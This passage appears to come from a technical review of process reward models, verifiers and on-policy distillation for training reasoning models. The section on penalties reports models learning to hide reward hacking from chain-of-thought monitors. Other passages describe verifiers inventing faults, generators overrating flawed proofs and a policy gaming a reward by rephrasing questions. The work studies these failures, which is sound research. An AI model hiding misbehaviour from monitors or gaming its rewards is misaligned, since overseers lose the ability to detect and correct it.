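Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept part of Moonshot's premise. They write that a policy may need to produce simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer, so a PRM should reward progress towards the answer and not correctness. They also point out that rewarding progress by the policy's own chance of success gives the same update as outcome rewards alone. To add information, they measure progress with a second policy, called the prover. The credit for step a_t is

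$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t)\big]$$

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, V^μ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly from a partial solution, and α is a weight. A learned model, which they call a process advantage verifier, predicts the term in brackets.

Each step gets credit only for its own change in the prover's chance, not for later ones. If the method also added the later changes, the total would reduce to the final result minus a baseline, and the prover would make no difference on average. Crediting each change separately lets the prover influence training but loses the guarantee from 1999. If the prover ranks steps very differently from the policy, training could reinforce the wrong steps.

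One simple prover runs the policy K times and keeps a correct attempt if there is one. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table applies this formula to two invented steps.

| Step | Policy's chance of success | Change for the policy | Change for best of 4 | Change for best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step in a hard problem | 2% to 5% | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
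| Mistake in an easier problem | 50% to 20% | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.001 |

A stronger prover makes progress on the hard problem easier to see, but the best-of-32 prover barely penalises the mistake because it almost always recovers from it. Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps most when its scores clearly separate the policy's possible steps without contradicting the policy's own values too much. A prover weaker than the policy can meet this condition.

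An accurate score can also reward the wrong thing. When the team rewarded each step for a strong prover's chance of success after it, rather than for how much the step changed that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A high score for rephrasing is accurate, because a strong prover can still solve the restated problem. The team's method would give rephrasing no reward, because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success.

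The team also tested the idea without verifier error by supplying exact values for the prover's progress in a toy task. The policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 15, and it earned a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. Training with the exact values needed about a tenth as many samples as training with outcome rewards alone and reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. But the benefit appeared only with provers of intermediate strength. When the prover was too weak or too strong, even exact scores were close to zero for most steps and added little.

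The team trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. With the progress reward added, the models achieved over 7% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone (the abstract says over 6%) and reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies. Both policies overtook their provers within a few updates, but the verifier kept helping even though the team never retrained it.

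Rewarding progress also seems to have increased exploration, which Moonshot feared step-level penalties would reduce. The smaller model got at least one of N attempts right more often after training with progress rewards than with outcome rewards, for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained with outcome rewards did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. The model trained with progress rewards also solved more of the hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

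The same scores helped guide a search. A search that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest chance of success can keep one that just got slightly worse and drop another that just improved a lot. Adding the prover's progress to the score made search more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself.

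These results answer part of Moonshot's objection, since step-level rewards can encourage exploration if they measure progress. They don't resolve the objection for reasoning models, because the Gemma models wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than long chains of thought full of corrections.

### Penalties that teach a model to leave things out

Chain-of-thought monitoring uses an automated system to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that outcome rewards suit this monitoring because they affect the reasoning only through its contribution to the final answer. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. Grading the reasoning directly adds that pressure, because the model can then be penalised for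 stating the plan.

In 2025, OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that including a chain-of-thought monitor in the training reward could help at first, but stronger training against the monitor could lead a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google had unintentionally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning during that run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

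During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and might have concluded that the model was improving.

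In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which can increase during training for other reasons.

### Do rewards for correct steps have the same effect?

Korbak and colleagues argue that directly supervising a chain of thought could make it less faithful, whether the model is trained to use valid reasoning steps, write shorter reasoning, or avoid offensive content. They don't measure this effect for training on valid steps, and the OpenAI and Google results both concern penalties for misconduct.

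A perfect PRM can score only what the model writes. Suppose a policy has memorized the answer to a competition problem and then writes a flawless derivation of it. The PRM would give every step full marks, although the policy didn't use the derivation to get the answer. A rule-based reward would also give the response full marks, but it wouldn't add reward for the derivation. Similarly, a policy that loses reward for each wrong line could stop writing down guesses and doubts. Moonshot was concerned that the policy would stop trying uncertain ideas, but the policy might instead keep trying them without writing them down.

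A perfectly accurate step verifier probably gives a model less incentive to hide its reasoning than a penalty for misconduct does. A model that hides a shortcut avoids the penalty and can still earn the outcome reward. A wrong step, however, usually makes a right answer less likely, so the model gains more by reasoning better than by hiding the step. On hard problems, a model also needs its chain of thought as working memory and can't easily do the whole calculation without it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that unfaithful reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write its reasoning to get the answer. The risk from correctness rewards is therefore likely to be greatest on problems that the model can already solve without writing out its reasoning.

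The risk of teaching a model to hide its reasoning also depends on what the PRM measures. If it scores each step by exactly how much that step changes the policy's own chance of success, the average update is the same as with outcome rewards, so it shouldn't add any pressure to hide reasoning. Using a separate prover's chance of success does add pressure, but towards text that another model can build on, which might even make the reasoning more readable. Setlur and colleagues' main results are about accuracy and efficiency, so they don't show whether this happens.

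Some training on the chain of thought can make it more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, this restored most or all of a monitor's lost performance. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been altered in this way. The objective rewards a close link between what the model writes in its reasoning and what it does, whereas a PRM rewards correct steps whether or not the model relied on them.

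Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training only a model's outputs to look safe can make its reasoning look safe too. The model may generalize from its outputs to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning as well.

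DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't give monitoring as a reason for avoiding PRMs in January 2025. Moonshot even rewarded shorter responses, a kind of direct pressure that Korbak and colleagues warn about. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, described a tentative industry consensus that chains of thought are worth preserving. A developer with a cheap and accurate PRM would now have monitoring as a reason for caution, and making the PRM more accurate wouldn't remove it.

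Korbak and colleagues don't treat that reason as decisive. They suggest that grading the reasoning could make models reason more safely and help supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability if grading the reasoning greatly improved a model's alignment.

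## What do developers do when there is no final answer to check?

Outcome rewards worked as a substitute for PRMs in mathematics and code because a program could check the results. Proofs have no such result, and in January 2025 both DeepSeek and Moonshot left them out of their reinforcement learning questions. Ten months later DeepSeek trained a proof-writing model with a learned verifier that grades each proof as a whole. Both companies now use language models to judge responses to open-ended requests. In 2026 several developers also adopted on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that a student model writes.

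### DeepSeek's case against final-answer rewards

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking more than the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, and many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. The paper adds that models trained on final answers still write many invalid proofs. To fix these, a model must be able to find the errors, but the paper reports that such models judge proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

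Some developers have the model write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle. A program can then check every step, which provides a rule-based reward for the reasoning itself. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) this way, though it needed a lot of computation, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. DeepSeek wanted a verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, partly because better informal reasoning can also guide formal proofs.

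Shao and colleagues started from the fact that people can find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution. If repeated, determined attempts to find a fault all fail, the proof is more likely to be valid.

### Training a verifier for whole proofs

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. One of its general-purpose models wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

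- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified.
- **0.5** for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details.
- **0** for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a summary of any issues it finds, and ends with one of these scores. At first, DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

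where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

This reward does not depend on the issues that the verifier lists, so a verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0 because of a nonexistent mistake and still earn the full reward.

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. The verifier's reward then became

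$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented faults now earns nothing, provided that the meta-verifier notices.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. But the quality grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. New grades from experts would have been better evidence that the analyses had improved.

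### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Once it had a verifier, DeepSeek trained a model, which it calls the generator, to write proofs. The simplest reward is the verifier's score. But when DeepSeek prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis of it in the verifier's format, ending with its own score s′. The reward is

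$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and R_meta is the quality grade for the self-analysis. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case, which requires a quality grade of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
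| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed, but nothing for presenting the same proof as correct. The weights also discourage it from writing hopeless proofs just to grade them accurately, since a partly sound proof receives 0.38 even with a worthless self-analysis. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

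### Replacing the human annotators

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review, and then automated the rest of the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports an issue m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of those assessments confirm the issue.
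3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, it gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. If a single analysis spots a subtle flaw 20% of the time, at least one of eight analyses will spot it 83% of the time, and at least one of 32 will spot it 99.9% of the time. Sampling more analyses therefore makes a wrong proof more likely to fail, whereas sampling more completions in Monte Carlo estimation made a wrong step more likely to pass. More analyses also produce more false alarms, so the confirmation step is essential.

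More sampling doesn't help if the verifier never detects the flaw in a proof. The flawed proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it.

In the last two rounds of training, the automated process replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement when they checked, but give no figure.

### Results in competitions

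Human experts graded the final competition proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier being right. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on a fifth.

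These scores required a lot of computation. For each problem, DeepSeek generated 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and had the model write a revised proof for each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 of its analyses. If every revised proof also received 64 analyses, a single problem could require about half a million analyses.

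The generator also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems when each model had one attempt at each proof. But DeepSeek graded those proofs with its own verifier. The generator had an advantage because it was trained to score well with that verifier, so the experts' grades are more convincing.

When the model failed to solve a problem, its self-analysis usually identified the real gaps in its proof. This is useful when no reference solution exists, because readers need to know whether to trust the proof. A reward based only on the final answer does not train a model to do this.

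### The obstacles from 2025, ten months later

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier returns one score for a whole proof, so it is not a process reward model in the strict sense. Even when an analysis identifies the exact line that fails, the reward doesn't penalise that line more than the others.

DeepSeek graded whole proofs, so it never had to define what counts as a step. The verifier reads only the finished proof, so it doesn't have to judge the questions and abandoned attempts in the chain of thought before it. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded also puts less direct pressure on the model to hide things there.

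To get started, DeepSeek needed experts who understood olympiad mathematics to score both proofs and analyses. Labelling became cheaper once the verifier's repeated analyses could replace those experts.

Meta-verification addresses only one form of reward hacking, in which the verifier earns its own reward by inventing faults. It does less to stop the generator from finding proofs that the verifier overrates. DeepSeek's main protection against that was retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs. Shao and colleagues don't compare the verifier's scores with experts' scores during training, so the amount of exploitation is unknown. The competition results show that any exploitation didn't stop the generator from becoming very good at proofs.

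DeepSeek accepted the extra work and complexity of retraining the verifier. In each round, it trained the verifier first, then trained the generator starting from the verifier's weights. It then combined both abilities in one model, which became the starting point for the next verifier. In January 2025, retraining had looked like a poor use of resources compared with a reliable answer check that needed none, but no such check existed for proofs in ordinary prose.

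### Judges for open-ended requests

A request for an essay or advice has many acceptable answers, so marking a response correct or incorrect, as one would a proof, doesn't suit it. For these requests, Moonshot had Kimi K2, its 2025 model, act as its own critic. The model wrote several responses to a request and ranked them by comparing pairs against written criteria, or rubrics. Some rubrics expressed general values, some targeted known forms of reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request.

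Moonshot kept the critic up to date by training it on the policy's latest responses to questions that a program could check, which also tied the critic to some objective evidence. This approach still relies on the critic getting better at judging prose as it gets better at judging mathematics.

Kimi K2's training also used a judge model to detect sentences that made factual claims unsupported by the source material. Of Moonshot's reward models, this is the closest to a process reward model. But the training formula used a single reward for each response, so the model's judgments of individual sentences did not become separate rewards.

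*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes much wider use of such judges, which it calls generative reward models. Moonshot used a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. For coding agents, search agents and other systems, it also used generative reward models, in addition to those checks, to assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and the appearance of finished work. To limit reward hacking, it used several alternative rubrics so that a policy couldn't succeed by satisfying just one.

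DeepSeek went further in merging the policy with the judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it stopped using conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy evaluates responses against rubrics, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train its judging alongside its other skills. DeepSeek reports that this took only a small, varied set of human annotations because the model could use its own reasoning when evaluating.

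This also removes the need to store and retrain a separate reward model, which DeepSeek had complained about in 2025. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports lower training costs and better performance on hard tasks from a similar design, although its experiments covered only HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

The weakness is that the policy and the judge share blind spots. A model that doesn't know a claim is false will probably both write the claim and approve it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* calls its scoring highly robust, but its account of the method includes no experiment comparing the combined model with a separate judge.

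Rubrics can also reward partial progress. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that used individual criteria as intermediate goals in complex reasoning, which gives a policy something to learn from when complete success is rare. A criterion such as "cites a primary source for the main claim" can apply anywhere in a response, so nobody has to divide the response into steps. Someone still has to write good criteria for each task. In the same paper, the policy researches and writes the rubrics itself, which saves labour but lets the policy influence both its work and the standard for judging it.

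### Agents and their intermediate actions

Process rewards seem well suited to agents, whose actions already divide the work into steps. Researchers have tried scoring the steps of agents that answer medical questions, search images and edit video. *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) proposes verifiable process rewards at several levels, which would avoid relying on a learned judge to score each action.

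Moonshot took a more conservative approach in Kimi K2.5, giving all the tokens in a response the same advantage, as in Kimi k1.5. No action therefore gets separate credit, even when a generative reward model has contributed to the score.

Kimi K2.5 can also run a group of agents, in which one model, the orchestrator, gives tasks to the others. A good final result doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. Moonshot avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator.

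Moonshot did use process information to prepare training data for Kimi K2. Each synthetic tool-use task came with a rubric listing success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use and points to check along the way. A judge compared each attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones as examples for the model to imitate. The judge's mistakes do less harm here than they would if its judgments were used as a training reward, because the model can't learn to exploit them.

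Moonshot also discouraged wasted reasoning in Kimi K2.5 without judging the reasoning itself. Its method, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, a response that exceeds a token budget gets no reward, but only on problems that the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model can write up to the full length limit. Moonshot sets the budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem.

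On an earlier Moonshot reasoning model, Toggle shortened output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance, and the model wrote far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. But like Kimi k1.5's reward for brevity, Toggle applies training pressure directly to the chain of thought.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives much finer feedback than any of these judges. The model being trained, called the student, generates its own response. At each token, the training algorithm then compares the probabilities that the student and a stronger teacher model assign to the possible next tokens. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher generated, so the student never learns what to do after its own mistakes.

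In the simpler version, the advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, y_t is the token, y_{<t} is the response so far, π_E is the teacher and π_θ is the student. PRIME's token rewards have a similar form, but they compare a verifier that is still learning with a frozen reference model.

The earlier algebra solution goes wrong at step 3, where the student writes 2x = 2 instead of 2x = 14. If the student gave the wrong "2" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, that token's advantage is about −3.9. In the correct opening steps, the student might give a token 0.90 and the teacher 0.95, for an advantage of about +0.05. Step 4 follows correctly from 2x = 2, so the teacher may well give it about the same probability as the student does, which would leave nearly all the penalty on the mistake in step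 3.

DeepSeek found this simpler version too noisy, because it uses only the one token that the student happened to write. *DeepSeek-V4* instead compares the full probability distributions over the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 tokens. With N teachers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from a teacher's, and w_i is the weight given to teacher i. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

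Storing every probability from every teacher would take an impractical amount of space, so DeepSeek saves only the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. It also groups the training examples by teacher so that only one teacher's final component has to be in GPU memory at a time.

DeepSeek used this method to build DeepSeek-V4, which the model's documentation dates to April 24, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The company first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then GRPO. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. This on-policy distillation entirely replaced the final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for this purpose in the previous generation.

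Other developers have made similar choices. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) names Xiaomi and Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, as users of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes / Oratis, in study notes also titled *Kimi K3*, add that Moonshot trained nine specialists for different combinations of task and effort and merged them by the same method.

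The method avoids most of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs. A token is already a well-defined unit, so there are no steps to define, and the teacher's probabilities replace labels. The teachers stay frozen, so they need no retraining. Teachers would also be hard to exploit the way some policies exploited PRMs. For example, a mathematics teacher would give "Thank you." a tiny probability as the reply to an algebra problem.

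But a teacher's score measures what the teacher would have written, not what is correct. It penalises valid approaches that the teacher would rarely take and doesn't penalise mistakes that the teacher shares. The loss is lowest when the student matches its teachers, so the method is better at passing on and combining skills than at creating new ones. Those skills have to come from other training. DeepSeek's specialists learned theirs from rule-based checks, test cases and a model judging responses against rubrics, and the company's account of their training doesn't include a learned step verifier.
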